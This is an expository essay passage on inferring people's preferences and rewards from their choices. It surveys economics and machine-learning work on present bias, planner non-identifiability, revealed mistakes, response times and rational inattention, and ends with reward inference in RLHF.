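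Their simplest case has three periods. In the second period, only one later period remains, and Ana gives it a weight of βδ, so her choices then reveal βδ. In the first period, she also gives the third period a weight of βδ². Dividing βδ² by βδ gives δ, and dividing βδ by δ gives β.

In realistic samples, however, only the product βδ can be estimated precisely. For example, β = 0.7 with δ = 0.96 and β = 0.8 with δ = 0.84 both give the next period a weight of 0.672, although the first person is more prone to temptation and the second is less patient. The proof also assumes that Ana foresees her future temptation, and it doesn't readily extend to people who expect to behave better next month than they will.

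In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Tsubota (2021) avoids this kind of exclusion restriction by using changes in people's choices over time when the process has a fixed end. This method, too, assumes that people foresee their temptation. It also requires limits on how rewards change from one date to the next, because Abbring and colleagues prove that every combination of β and δ fits if rewards can vary freely.

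Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for behavior distinctive of present bias, such as changing one's mind as a date approaches or paying to lock away one's savings. Changes of mind are weak evidence by themselves because, as Strack and Taubinsky showed, news about one's circumstances can also cause them.

### When another person's choices matter

Inferring rewards is harder when they depend on what someone else does. An airline deciding whether to fly a route, for example, cares whether a competitor will fly it too. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) find that two kinds of variation are necessary.

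Suppose a competitor flies a route half the time. One airline earns 10 when it flies the route alone and 0 when it has competition, so it averages 5. Another airline always earns 5. While the competitor keeps to the same policy, the two airlines behave alike, and an analyst can't tell them apart by changing how their actions affect the future. If the competitor starts flying the route 80 percent of the time, the first airline's average falls to 2 and the second's remains 5. But changes in the competitor's policy can't remove the ambiguity from reward shaping. Removing it requires, in general, a change in the environment. In Liu and Lin's smallest example, with two states and two actions for each firm, the analyst needs two environments and three different competitor policies.

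Liu and Lin also show how weak the evidence can be even when these conditions hold. Competitor policies of 50.0, 50.1 and 50.2 percent are different enough to identify the rewards in principle. But if a competitor's policy varies a tenth as much, the analyst needs about 100 times as much data for the same precision. If the reward depends on what two competitors do jointly, the analyst needs about 10,000 times as much.

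In data on U.S. air routes where both American and Southwest appear, Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter, so the data contain little information about what American would earn without it. Even for the most favorable comparison that the data identified, the margin of error was about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behavior. Narrowing it to that range would take roughly 35 times as much information.

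### Why a free planner defeats these remedies

All of these methods combine evidence from different states, dates, people or environments, which is valid only if the same planner produced all the behavior. Liu and Lin state explicitly that the reward, the discount factor and the distribution of hidden shocks must be the same in every environment.

Relaxing this assumption even slightly can undo the identification. When the bus route changed, Ana's behavior ruled out the shaped rewards because they implied that she would ride 88 percent of the time from home, and she rode 73 percent. But suppose σ, which measures how random her choices are, can differ between the two environments. If it rises from 1 to 2 after the change, the shaped rewards also imply 73 percent at home. They match her behavior at the office too, where both the original and shaped rewards imply that she moves 60 percent of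 the time. Letting this one number vary again leaves the analyst with two rewards that fit everything he has seen. Such a rise is plausible, since people may well choose more erratically while getting used to something new.

An unknown but constant σ would do no harm, because it affects only the scale of the rewards. The analyst can therefore leave a few features of the planner unspecified if he has evidence about them or if they are constant.

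The method fails if the planner is completely free, because the planner may then work differently in each environment. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner can reproduce Ana's behavior before and after the route change under every reward, so watching her in more environments doesn't rule any of them out.

The other remedies fail for the same reason. An exclusion restriction makes the immediate rewards in two states equal, but a free planner can still produce different behavior in those states, even if the person doesn't care about the future. An anchor action gives the analyst some of the rewards, but he can infer the others only if he knows how Ana's choices depend on differences in reward. Even if he knew three of her four rewards exactly, he could learn nothing about the fourth from her behavior.

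## Learning how people err from choices whose goal is known

An observer who can't assume a planner may still be able to learn one. In the earlier example, the observer knew only that Ana either always picks the higher-scoring action or always picks the lower-scoring one, so he couldn't tell whether her weekend away was a good idea. Suppose he now offers her $10 or $5, and she takes the $10. Hardly anyone would doubt that she prefers $10, so she picked the higher-scoring action. If she uses the same planner for her savings, he can rule out three of the six rewards that fit her behavior, and under the other three she was right to go.

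Economists and machine-learning researchers have both used this strategy. They find choices whose goal is known, learn from them how people turn goals into actions, and apply the resulting planner where the goal is unknown. In Ana's case, the strategy depends heavily on her handling her savings the way she handles a choice between two sums of money, and she might not.

### Telling a mistake from a taste

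Kőszegi and Rabin apply the strategy to the coin-flip gambler mentioned earlier. Let (x, y) be a bet that pays $x if the next flip is heads and $y if it is tails. Before seeing any flips, she prefers (120, 90) to (85, 120). This makes sense if the coin is fair, because the bets are then worth $105 and $102.50 on average. After three heads in a row, she switches to (85, 120).

If money is worth the same to her however the coin lands, as they assume, her switch shows that she believes tails is now "due", which is the gambler's fallacy. If she wants as much money as possible on average, she must believe the chance of tails is above 54 percent.

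Kőszegi and Rabin then replace the money with fruit. After three heads, she turns down a bet that pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails, and takes one that pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails. Before any flips, she prefers the bets with five pieces of fruit. An observer who knows about her fallacy can tell that she gives up a piece of fruit after three heads so that the oranges come with tails, which she now considers more likely. So she likes oranges more than apples, and would choose them if no coin were involved.

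Her fallacy also affects which options are good for her. Suppose she can bet either on the coin that has just landed heads three times, choosing between the two money bets above, or on a new coin, choosing between (120, 89) and (84, 120). On the old coin she would choose a bet worth $102.50, and on the new one a bet worth $104.50. She is better off with the new coin, but she might choose the old one because its bets pay more and it seems more predictable.

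If she simply enjoyed betting on tails after a run of heads, her choices between fruit bets would reveal nothing about which fruit she likes.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, turn the example into a procedure. The analyst assumes just enough about preferences for bets to reveal beliefs, then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If the two differ, she looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains behavior in as many other settings as possible.

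A similar method can test people's predictions about themselves. On the first of the month, Ana could attach a $1 bonus to either saving or spending, and collect it if she chooses that option on the fifteenth. If the dollar is too small to change what she does, she should attach it to the option she expects to choose. If she always attaches it to saving but always spends, she is overestimating her self-control. The inference is weaker if she sometimes saves, because she might attach the bonus to saving to motivate herself. Kőszegi and Rabin write that they have found no way to measure beliefs in such cases.

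Even a clear mistake can leave the person's preference in doubt. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anesthetics, and would choose to do so if she had to decide in advance. During labor, she asks for them, so her prediction was wrong. She may have failed to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is better for her. Or she may lack the self-control to carry out a plan that she still endorses, in which case her earlier choice is better. To find out which, Kőszegi and Rabin recommend looking for other behavior that the two explanations predict differently.

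For errors like failing to imagine pain, Kőszegi and Rabin suggest asking people about a state while they are in it. A hungry person, for example, knows what food is worth to them when hungry. To compare states, the analyst can measure what people would pay for food in each one, using something whose value doesn't depend on hunger, such as retirement savings. This recovers preferences only if people judge their current state correctly. They note that people may judge impulsive purchases better after the impulse has passed.

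### Serving to win

Professional tennis players have a fairly clear goal. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024), Anderson, Rosen and colleagues studied service games, in which one player serves until somebody has at least four points and leads by two. Rawat and Rust explain that a server's reward can be set at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which makes it possible to estimate his beliefs.

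For each serve, the data record the score, the outcome and whether the player aimed to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The researchers used these data to estimate how often serves in each direction landed in and won the point. They allowed the odds to depend on the score and recent serves, then worked backward from the end of the game to find the best direction in every situation.

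A server who mixes directions optimally should have the same chance of winning with each, since he could otherwise gain by using the better one more. Anderson and colleagues rejected this equality for most of the leading pairs of players they tested. Rafael Nadal won 71 percent of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and they estimate that he could have won 91.5 percent if he had chosen better directions and Djokovic had played the same way. Small improvements on each point add up over a game, so a server who wins 55 percent of points instead of 50 wins about 62 percent of games.

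To find out what kind of mistake this was, Anderson and colleagues fitted models in which servers try to win but may have false beliefs about their chances. The models differ in whether a server looks ahead to the end of the game, looks ahead to the end of the point, or considers only the current serve. Random error played little part in any of them, and the researchers conclude that the mistakes came mainly from false beliefs, which the players were fairly good at acting on.

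Knowing the reward was not enough to identify the rest of the planner. The model in which players look ahead to the end of the game can explain Nadal's serves to Roger Federer only if Nadal believed that he won 64 percent of his service games, when he actually won 79 percent. The researchers rejected this model for nine of the ten leading pairs because it implied such pessimism. Models in which players look less far ahead usually fitted better, and they imply different beliefs. The false beliefs we infer from the same serves can therefore depend on how far ahead we think the players plan.

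There are also reasons to doubt the size of the mistakes. Walker and Wooders found in 2001 that win rates were equal across directions, and several later studies with more data agreed. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result mainly to their focus on whole games, where small advantages are easier to detect. A reviewer objected that players know things the data omit, such as who is tired or injured. Anderson and colleagues reply that their strategies would win more often on average even without this information. They acknowledge that receivers would adapt to a new strategy, which might quickly erode the gains. Only a trial on court, they say, could show how much would remain.

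### Better-informed choosers

When a goal is less obvious than winning, economists sometimes compare people who seem to want the same thing but know different amounts about how to get it. Pharmacists know that a store-brand headache remedy can have the same active ingredient as a famous brand. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bronnenberg and colleagues found that pharmacists were much less likely than other shoppers to pay extra for the famous brand. If both groups want the same things from a painkiller, this suggests that knowing more would save many of the other shoppers money.

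But pharmacists may differ from other people in more than knowledge. Allcott and Taubinsky avoided this problem in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (2015) by giving randomly chosen people information about the running costs of light bulbs and measuring how it changed what they would pay for efficient ones. They concluded that moderate subsidies for efficient bulbs might benefit buyers, but that poor information and inattention did not by themselves justify banning inefficient ones. This approach treats people's informed choices as correct, so it would mismeasure their mistakes if they ignored the information or chose efficient bulbs to please the experimenters.

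Goldin and Reck's *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020) infers preferences from people whose choices don't depend on how an option is presented. Suppose 80 of 100 employees join a retirement plan when the employer enrolls them automatically, and 40 join when they have to sign up. If nobody does the opposite of what the default encourages, 40 employees always join, 20 never do, and 40 go along with the default. Assuming that the 60 consistent employees choose what they prefer, two-thirds of them want the plan.

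It is harder to tell what the other 40 want. If the same proportion of them want the plan as among the consistent employees, it suits about 67 of the 100 employees. If none of them want it, it suits 40, and if all of them do, it suits 80. People who follow defaults may well have different needs, so an analyst who picks a number in this range has to explain why the consistent employees are a good guide to the others.

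### Learning the planner with a neural network

In all of these studies, researchers already had some idea what the mistake might be. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a neural network could learn the planner without being told which errors to look for.

The subjects were simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that held rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, overestimated how reliably their moves would work, or underestimated it. Each of these six types also had a noisy version that used softmax choice.

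The first method used some known rewards. The researchers trained a network on 7,000 policies and their rewards, so that it learned to predict a policy from a reward. They then froze the network and searched for the rewards that best explained another 1,000 policies. The second method, which had no known rewards, started with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted the behavior. This method relies on people being close to rational.

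The researchers scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it inferred and measuring what share of the maximum true reward this earned. A network that assumed perfect planning averaged 67 percent across the twelve types, and one that assumed softmax choice averaged 80 percent. The method with known rewards averaged 90 percent, and two versions of the method that started near rationality averaged 85 and 86 percent.

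The near-rational start was essential. Without it, the two versions scored −4 and 3 percent. Yet the version that scored 3 percent predicted a perfect planner's moves in new grids better than any other method, with 72 percent correct. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem, in which a planner and a reward together can predict behavior well even if the reward is useless.

Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because the networks were poor at planning. When they replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, they recovered 98 percent of the reward for people who planned perfectly, compared with 87 percent for the network trained on known rewards. The exact algorithm did better even for people with biases it did not account for. For four of the five biased types without noise, it scored between 96 and 99 percent, while the trained network scored between 82 and 92. One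 likely reason is that someone with a bias often still reaches the most valuable square in these grids, and knowing which square that is gives an observer most of the information he needs.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from imprecise planning "dwarfed" the benefit of learning people's biases. Their results support this for people who make systematic errors without noise. But the exact algorithm scored only 9 percent for people who were noisy but otherwise rational, and it averaged 72 percent over all twelve types, compared with 90 percent for the trained network.

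### Going straight from behavior to reward

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid the problem of imprecise planning by leaving out the planner. They also start with behavior whose reward is known, but they train a network to predict the reward directly from the behavior. For every type of person on Shah and colleagues' grids, the network did at least as well as the earlier method with known rewards.

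They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one experiment, the demonstrator circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the real goal. After training on 1,280 such tasks, the network inferred rewards that gave the arm an average score of 0.93, where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal. An arm trained on the true reward scored 0.96. Standard imitation methods, which assume that demonstrators are competent, moved the arm farther from the goal than where it started.

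The network therefore learned from the known rewards that these demonstrators point the wrong way, which it could not have learned from behavior alone. But if a different demonstrator circled the real goal, this network would send the arm to the other side. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible accuracy as training data accumulate, but the proof requires new behavior to come from the same distribution as the training behavior. The method also needs a lot of labeled data. On a harder task, in which the arm had to pick up an object and place it, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 when the researchers used 80 tasks instead of 1,280 and 100 labeled states per task instead of 10,000. Like Shah and colleagues, they used simulated demonstrators, so neither study shows how well people's errors carry over from one setting to another.

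### Do errors carry over?

If the planner can be any function, it can work one way when the goal is known and another way when it isn't. Even after watching Ana make thousands of choices about money, fruit and tennis, an observer could not rule out any of the 4.3 billion planners from the counting example for her savings.

Every study in this section therefore needs to assume that people make the same errors in the new task as in the old one (a transfer assumption). Shah and colleagues explicitly assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks. A transfer assumption doesn't determine the sign of the reward, because a reversed planner can be just as consistent across tasks. The observer also needs some known rewards or an assumption that people are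 nearly rational.

The evidence on real people is mixed. Chen and colleagues studied supermarket customers. Many who used a rule of thumb in one experimental task also used it in another, but customers' consistency in the experiment did not predict their consistency in the supermarket.

An error may not carry over from what people say to what they do. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compares college players' stated targets with where their serves went. The stated targets were too risky, but the players' actual aim was much closer to optimal. A planner learned from the stated targets would have made the players look worse at serving than they were.

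People's errors can also depend on experience. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, give the example of drivers from North Dakota, who learn to watch for ice, and drivers from southern California, who may learn to ignore it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning people's errors assume a policy that stays fixed over time. A Californian who moves to North Dakota will presumably start noticing ice, so a planner learned from her first winter of driving may be wrong a few winters later.

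Some errors are hard to detect in the task used to infer them. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers who knew their goal but tended to overlook certain objects, and tried to infer these tendencies from their driving. They estimated the tendency to overlook traffic cones more accurately than the tendency to overlook parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually attended to parked cars anyway, so the tendency rarely affected what they did. An observer could easily conclude that such a driver doesn't tend to overlook parked cars, and be surprised when she does so in a situation where they seem less important.

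We can test the transfer assumption with two tasks whose goals are both known, by learning the planner from one and using it to predict choices in the other. Suppose someone expects tails after three heads. If she expects another red after three reds at roulette, a simple theory of the gambler's fallacy doesn't carry over. If the theory does predict her bets at roulette and several other games, we have some reason to trust it for her choices between fruit bets.

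However, tests of this kind cannot cover the tasks that matter most, because their goals are unknown. Those tasks may also differ from the test tasks in ways that affect people's errors. A tennis professional serves thousands of times a year and sees the result within seconds, while Ana decides how much to save once a month and may not feel the consequences for decades. She has had much less chance to learn from her mistakes, so a planner based on choices with quick feedback could make her savings decisions look more deliberate than they are.

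### Who decides which choices are correct?

An observer who uses known goals as a benchmark has to decide which goals count as known. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption. Critics worry that economists will use such methods to impose their own values on people while claiming to correct mistakes.

Kőszegi and Rabin reply that they infer a person's preferences from her own behavior. In most of their examples, the method could recommend any of the options, depending on what she does. They concede that their assumptions may involve value judgments, but argue that this is equally true of standard revealed preference, which treats every choice as correct.

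That is a good answer to an economist who considers the standard approach neutral. But it doesn't show that any particular benchmark is right, and some are much easier to defend than others. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that even the assumption that a gambler values a dollar equally after heads and after tails can fail when she has something else at stake. An investor who owns stocks might bet on a market crash because she would need the money then, even if she doesn't think a crash is likely.

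The pharmacist benchmark is more open to dispute. A shopper may find a familiar brand reassuring and feel better for having taken it. Whether her extra spending is a mistake depends on whether we count reassurance as part of what she wants from a painkiller, and we can't settle that by looking at what pharmacists buy.

For Ana, the outcome depends on which of her choices the observer uses as the benchmark. If he treats her plan on the first of the month as correct, he will learn a planner that gives in to temptation, and a banking app that relies on it will lock her money away. If he treats her choice on the fifteenth as correct, he will learn a planner that underestimates the value of seeing friends, and the app will not intervene. He might learn a good deal from her bets on coin flips about how she judges probabilities, but not which of these two choices to treat as correct.

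## Adding evidence other than choices

An observer who can't decide which of Ana's choices to treat as correct can look for other evidence. He can ask what she expected when she spent the $200, time her decisions, compare what she did with the facts she could have checked, or ask her afterward how she feels. Each kind of evidence can separate explanations that fit her choices equally well, but only if he assumes something about how it relates to what she believes or wants.

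### Asking people what they expect

Ana may have spent the money because she wanted the weekend more than the savings, or she may have preferred saving but believed a false rumor about a bonus.

In the earlier example, the weekend was worth 8 to her, and saving was worth 10 without a bonus and 6 with one. With those tastes, spending makes sense only if she thinks the chance of a bonus is above 50 percent. If she says it is 5 percent, the rumor can't explain why she spent the money. If she says 95 percent, the rumor can explain it, though she may also have come to like the weekend more.

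Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists should ask people for such probabilities instead of assuming that they know the true ones. He illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that they care about fairness. Manski considers proposers with two kinds of taste and three kinds of belief. For a sum of $12, they would make these offers:

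| What the proposer believes about the chance of acceptance | Offer if she cares only about her own money | Offer if she cares equally about both people's money |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50 percent for an offer of $0 to 100 percent for $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from 0 percent for an offer of $0 to 100 percent for $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0 percent for an offer of $0 to 100 percent for $12 | $6 | $8 |

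Four of the six types offer half. An experimenter could ask a proposer who offered $6 what she expected. An answer matching the first row shows that she cares about the responder, and one matching the third row shows that she doesn't. If her answer matches the second row, the experimenter still can't tell and would need to observe a different choice, such as one in which the responder can't refuse.

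Wrong assumptions about people's beliefs can also lead economists to misjudge what people want. Suppose students care a great deal about future earnings but don't realize that college pays off more for those with higher ability. An economist who assumes they know this will see that high-ability students are no more likely to enroll, and may conclude that students don't care about earnings. Manski finds it implausible that students would know the true returns to college, since labor economists have far more data and still disagree about them.

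Stated beliefs could also help researchers choose between the competing models of professional tennis players' serves discussed earlier, because the models imply different beliefs. Researchers could ask players how often they expect to win and see which model matches their answers.

To use the answers, an analyst has to assume that people report their beliefs honestly and act on the beliefs they report. This assumption can fail, as it did for the college tennis players who stated riskier targets than they aimed for. People may also have no precise probability in mind, so Manski suggests letting them give a range. Someone's current beliefs may not help predict her behavior in a new situation unless the analyst knows how she would form beliefs there.

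Asking Ana about her beliefs can't separate all three stories about her, even if she answers honestly. If she knew there was no bonus, she may have either wanted the weekend more or given in to temptation.

### How long people take to choose

Someone may choose one option more often even though the other is better for her on average, because her wants may vary from day to day. Suppose Ana faces the same choice between saving and spending many times, and saves 60 percent of the time. Most economists would infer that she prefers saving. But if saving is better by 1 on 60 percent of days and spending is better by 3 on the others, spending is better on average by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

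Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, start from the fact that an analyst cannot infer average preferences from choice frequencies without assuming something about the noise. Analysts who use softmax choice assume that the noise has a particular symmetric shape. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times instead. People usually decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. Moyer and Landauer (1967) found this even when people only had to say which of two numbers was greater.

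Let p be the share of decisions in which Ana saves. Let F_save(t) be the share of her decisions to save that take at most t seconds, and F_spend(t) the same for her decisions to spend. Then saving is at least as good for her on average if

F_spend(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_save(t) for every t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that the condition requires Ana to choose saving within any given time limit at least as often as she chooses spending within it.

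To see why this works, suppose Ana takes under two seconds exactly when one option is better by more than 3. She then saves in under two seconds exactly when saving is better by more than 3, and likewise for spending. If the condition holds at every time limit, then for every size k, saving is better by more than k at least as often as spending is. The average advantage of saving is the first frequency minus the second, added up over all values of k, so it can't be negative. The analyst doesn't need to know which time corresponds to which k, only to assume that larger differences produce faster decisions and that the relation is the same for both options.

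In the example, Ana decides slowly when she saves and quickly when she spends, because the difference is then 3. The condition fails, so the analyst draws no conclusion from her saving 60 percent of the time. If she took equally long to decide in both cases, the condition would hold, and he could conclude that she prefers saving.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their condition recovers every preference correctly if the noise is symmetric, as in softmax choice. An analyst who believes in softmax choice therefore loses nothing by using the condition, and it protects him if that belief is wrong.

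If he assumes symmetric noise, he can also use response times to predict choices he has never observed. Suppose Ana picks the beach over the mountains 75 percent of the time and over the city 80 percent of the time. Let m be the beach's average advantage over the mountains. Because the noise is symmetric, the advantage on a given day exceeds 2m as often as it falls below zero, which is 25 percent of the time. Those days account for the fastest third (25/75) of her choices of the beach over the mountains, so the slowest time in that third is how long she takes when the advantage is exactly 2m. For the city, the corresponding group is the fastest quarter (20/80). If the slowest time is 4 seconds in the first group and 3 seconds in the second, the beach has a smaller average advantage over the mountains than over the city, so Ana prefers the mountains to the city. Comparing average times could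 give the wrong answer.

The assumption about speed is least convincing where self-control is involved. Ana may spend quickly on impulse, and the analyst would infer that she strongly prefers spending. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses complicate the relation between speed and correct choices. Their method also treats what she wants on average as her true preference, which is a decision about which days count.

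Researchers have also begun to use response times in surveys. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) use them to infer a group's preferences and to measure bias in its answers.

### Response times in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have mainly used response times to learn preferences from fewer questions. They assume a more specific model, the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better until the total reaches a barrier at +a or −a, and then chooses the corresponding option. If r is the difference in reward between the options, the evidence drifts toward the better one at rate r. The probability of choosing the first option is

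1/(1 + exp(−2ar))

which is softmax choice. If we record a choice of the first option as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, then

r/a = (average choice)/(average decision time)

Decision times are useful when people almost always choose the same way. With a = 1, someone picks the better option 99.75 percent of the time when r = 3 and 99.97 percent of the time when r = 4. Telling these rates apart would take thousands of choices, but the average decision time falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25.

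*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shop that shows people products they nearly always skip. The choices barely distinguish one product from another, but people may be quicker to skip the ones they dislike most. The researchers studied a *bandit* problem, in which a system chooses its questions as it goes and has limited time to find a person's favorite option. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to three existing datasets of choices and response times, including one of 42 people choosing between food gambles and one of 31 people choosing snacks. They then used the fitted models to simulate answers to new questions.

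In all three datasets, the system picked the wrong favorite less often when it used response times. It did about as well without data on how much of each response time people spent reading the question. A system that used only choices and focused on close comparisons did worse, partly because people take longer to make them.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted the idea to training on existing data. They proved that when rewards are linear in the options' features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error with response times grows only polynomially. For a single comparison repeated many times, their formulas imply that an analyst without response times needs 1.8 times as many answers for the same precision if the person picks the better option 88 percent of the time, and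 about 34 times as many if the person picks it 99.75 percent of the time.

Their method estimates the average response time for each comparison as an intermediate step, and is designed so that small errors in these estimates barely affect the inferred reward. They tested it on a collection of about 500,000 generated images, using an existing scoring model in place of people's tastes. Their method recovered the model's scores more accurately than one that used only choices.

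In both studies, however, the drift-diffusion model that the method assumes also generated the answers. The results therefore show how much response times would help if people behaved like the model, but not how closely people match it. The barrier a is a particular concern because it measures how cautious someone is. If Ana is twice as cautious about savings as about snacks, the formula will make her preferences about savings look half as strong as they are. Li and colleagues also warn that people paid to answer questions online may let their attention wander, which makes their response times unreliable.

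### Comparing choices with the facts

Some apparent mistakes may be sensible. Suppose Ana sometimes pays a bill that contains an overcharge. She may be careless, or she may have decided that checking bills closely isn't worth the effort. An observer can't tell which is true from a list of the bills she paid. He also needs to know which bills were wrong, so that he can compare how often she disputes correct and incorrect ones.

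*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) shows how to use such data to test whether some cost of paying attention could explain a person's mistakes. The test has two conditions, and the analyst has to know what each outcome is worth to that person.

One condition is that Ana makes the best use of what she learns. Suppose half of all bills are wrong and she earns the same amount for each bill she judges correctly. If she is right only 40 percent of the time, she would do better by reversing every judgment, so she does not meet this condition.

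The other condition is that she couldn't gain by moving her attention between tasks. Suppose she earns $2 for a correct judgment in one task and $10 in another. If she is right 90 percent of the time in the $2 task and 60 percent in the $10 task, she earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = $7.80 on average from one judgment in each task. If she swapped her levels of attention, she would earn 0.6 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = $10.20 for the same total effort, so no cost of attention can explain her behavior.

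Now suppose she is right 60 percent of the time in the $2 task and 90 percent in the $10 task. She passes. The extra accuracy would have earned her 0.3 × $2 = $0.60 more in the $2 task, where she didn't make the effort, and it earned her 0.3 × $10 = $3 more in the $10 task, where she did. The analyst can infer that the extra attention must cost her between $0.60 and $3. More tasks with other prizes would narrow the range.

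An app could use this range to determine whether to check her bills for her. In the hotel example, by contrast, the observer had to use Ana's bookings alone to infer what she noticed. In their experiments, Caplin and Dean found that people adjusted their attention to the incentives in simple cases.

This test is closely related to Afriat's, except that the analyst knows the utility function and looks for a cost, instead of knowing the budgets and looking for a utility function. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that the condition on moving attention amounts to a set of Afriat inequalities with equal multipliers. If the multipliers could differ, the test would be easier to pass. Even the Ana who gave more attention to the $2 task would pass if a dollar could count at least five times as much to her there as in the $10 task.

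In 2020, Hoiles and colleagues applied tests of this kind to YouTube comments. Outside the laboratory, no experimenter sets the payoffs, so an analyst usually has to infer them too. The more freedom the analyst has in choosing them, the weaker the evidence from passing the test.

### Asking people how they feel

Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem showed that even a perfectly rational person's choices can't reveal which situations make her happiest. If the bank locks Ana's savings away in some months but not in others, the observer could ask her how happy she is in each case. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that if she is happier with the lock, a policymaker might not need to know whether her spending was a mistake or she disliked being tempted. But this assumes that reported happiness measures everything she cares about. When Benjamin and colleagues asked people which of two options they would choose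 and which would give them greater well-being, the two answers agreed 83 percent of the time on average. In the remaining cases, people may have been predicting their own mistakes, or they may have wanted something besides well-being, such as keeping a promise.

### Can a free planner explain this evidence too?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to all of this evidence, because its proof does not limit a policy to purchases. If we count Ana's statements, response times and happiness reports as actions, a planner that ignores the reward can produce all of them. A reversed planner can also produce them, by picking the worse option, picking it faster when it is much worse, and reporting happiness when Ana is miserable.

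Adding response times changes little. Suppose Ana's choices and response times satisfy the condition for preferring saving. The proof assumes that each day she picks the option that is better for her that day. If she picks the worse one, the same response times prove that she prefers spending. Caplin and Dean's test detects someone who reverses her judgments, but only because the analyst already knows what she is trying to earn.

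Looking inside Ana's brain would not settle the matter either. A complete wiring diagram would show which parts affect which, but not which parts are beliefs and which are preferences. An observer could call nearly the whole brain the planner and treat the reward as a small part that only passes signals along. This labeling resembles the indifferent pair, and it may be simpler than one most people would find reasonable. To rule it out, the observer would have to say more about what a preference is, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs in response to news.

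So new evidence always needs new assumptions. But these may be weaker than the ones they replace, and the observer can test some of them separately. To infer Ana's belief about the bonus from her spending, he needs to know her reward and the rest of her planner. To infer it from her answer, he needs to assume only that she understood the question and answered honestly. He can test this by asking about other events and seeing whether she bets accordingly. (Checking whether the events happen would test her accuracy, but an honest person can be wrong.)

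The assumption about response times can also be tested, but the evidence is stronger for questions with a right answer, whose difficulty researchers can measure directly. For matters of taste, they have to estimate how much someone prefers one option to another. Some of the studies that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite, on risk and on delayed rewards, did this by assuming the kind of noise found in softmax choice, an assumption that response times were supposed to make unnecessary. Other researchers use people's own ratings instead, but then they have to assume that the ratings are accurate.

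Combining several kinds of evidence can help if they are unlikely to mislead in the same way. Ana says she wants to save, saves quickly and is happier afterward, so someone who thinks she really wants to spend has to explain all three facts. But one explanation might cover several of them. If Ana grew up in a family that admired thrift, she might say she wants to save, and might feel guilty when she doesn't, whether or not saving is good for her.

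The evidence can also conflict. Suppose Ana says on the first of the month that she wants to save, takes two seconds to book the weekend on the fifteenth, enjoys it, and regrets it on Monday. Her statement and regret suggest that she prefers saving, while her speed and enjoyment suggest that she prefers the weekend. To weigh this evidence, the observer would have to know how temptation affects what she says, how fast she decides and how she feels, but those effects are part of the planner he is trying to learn.

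## Applying these strategies to human feedback on AI systems

Companies that train chatbots infer rewards from human behavior on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they ask raters which of two answers is better, infer a reward from those choices, and train the chatbot to give answers that score well under that reward. Like most economists, developers usually fix the planner in advance.

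### One planner for all raters

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is softmax choice with two options. If 70 percent of raters prefer A, the inferred reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

Developers rarely observe that 70 percent directly because real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out. They train a neural network on many comparisons of different answers, adjust it to make the observed choices as likely as possible, and rely on it to give similar answers similar rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation that often works well. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high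 rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward network but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so they can't show whether both answers are good or both are terrible. A developer could address this by adding an anchor, such as a refusal that is assumed to be worth 0 for every question. But refusing to help someone with chest pain is worse than refusing to write a joke, and the comparisons would not reveal that the assumption is wrong.

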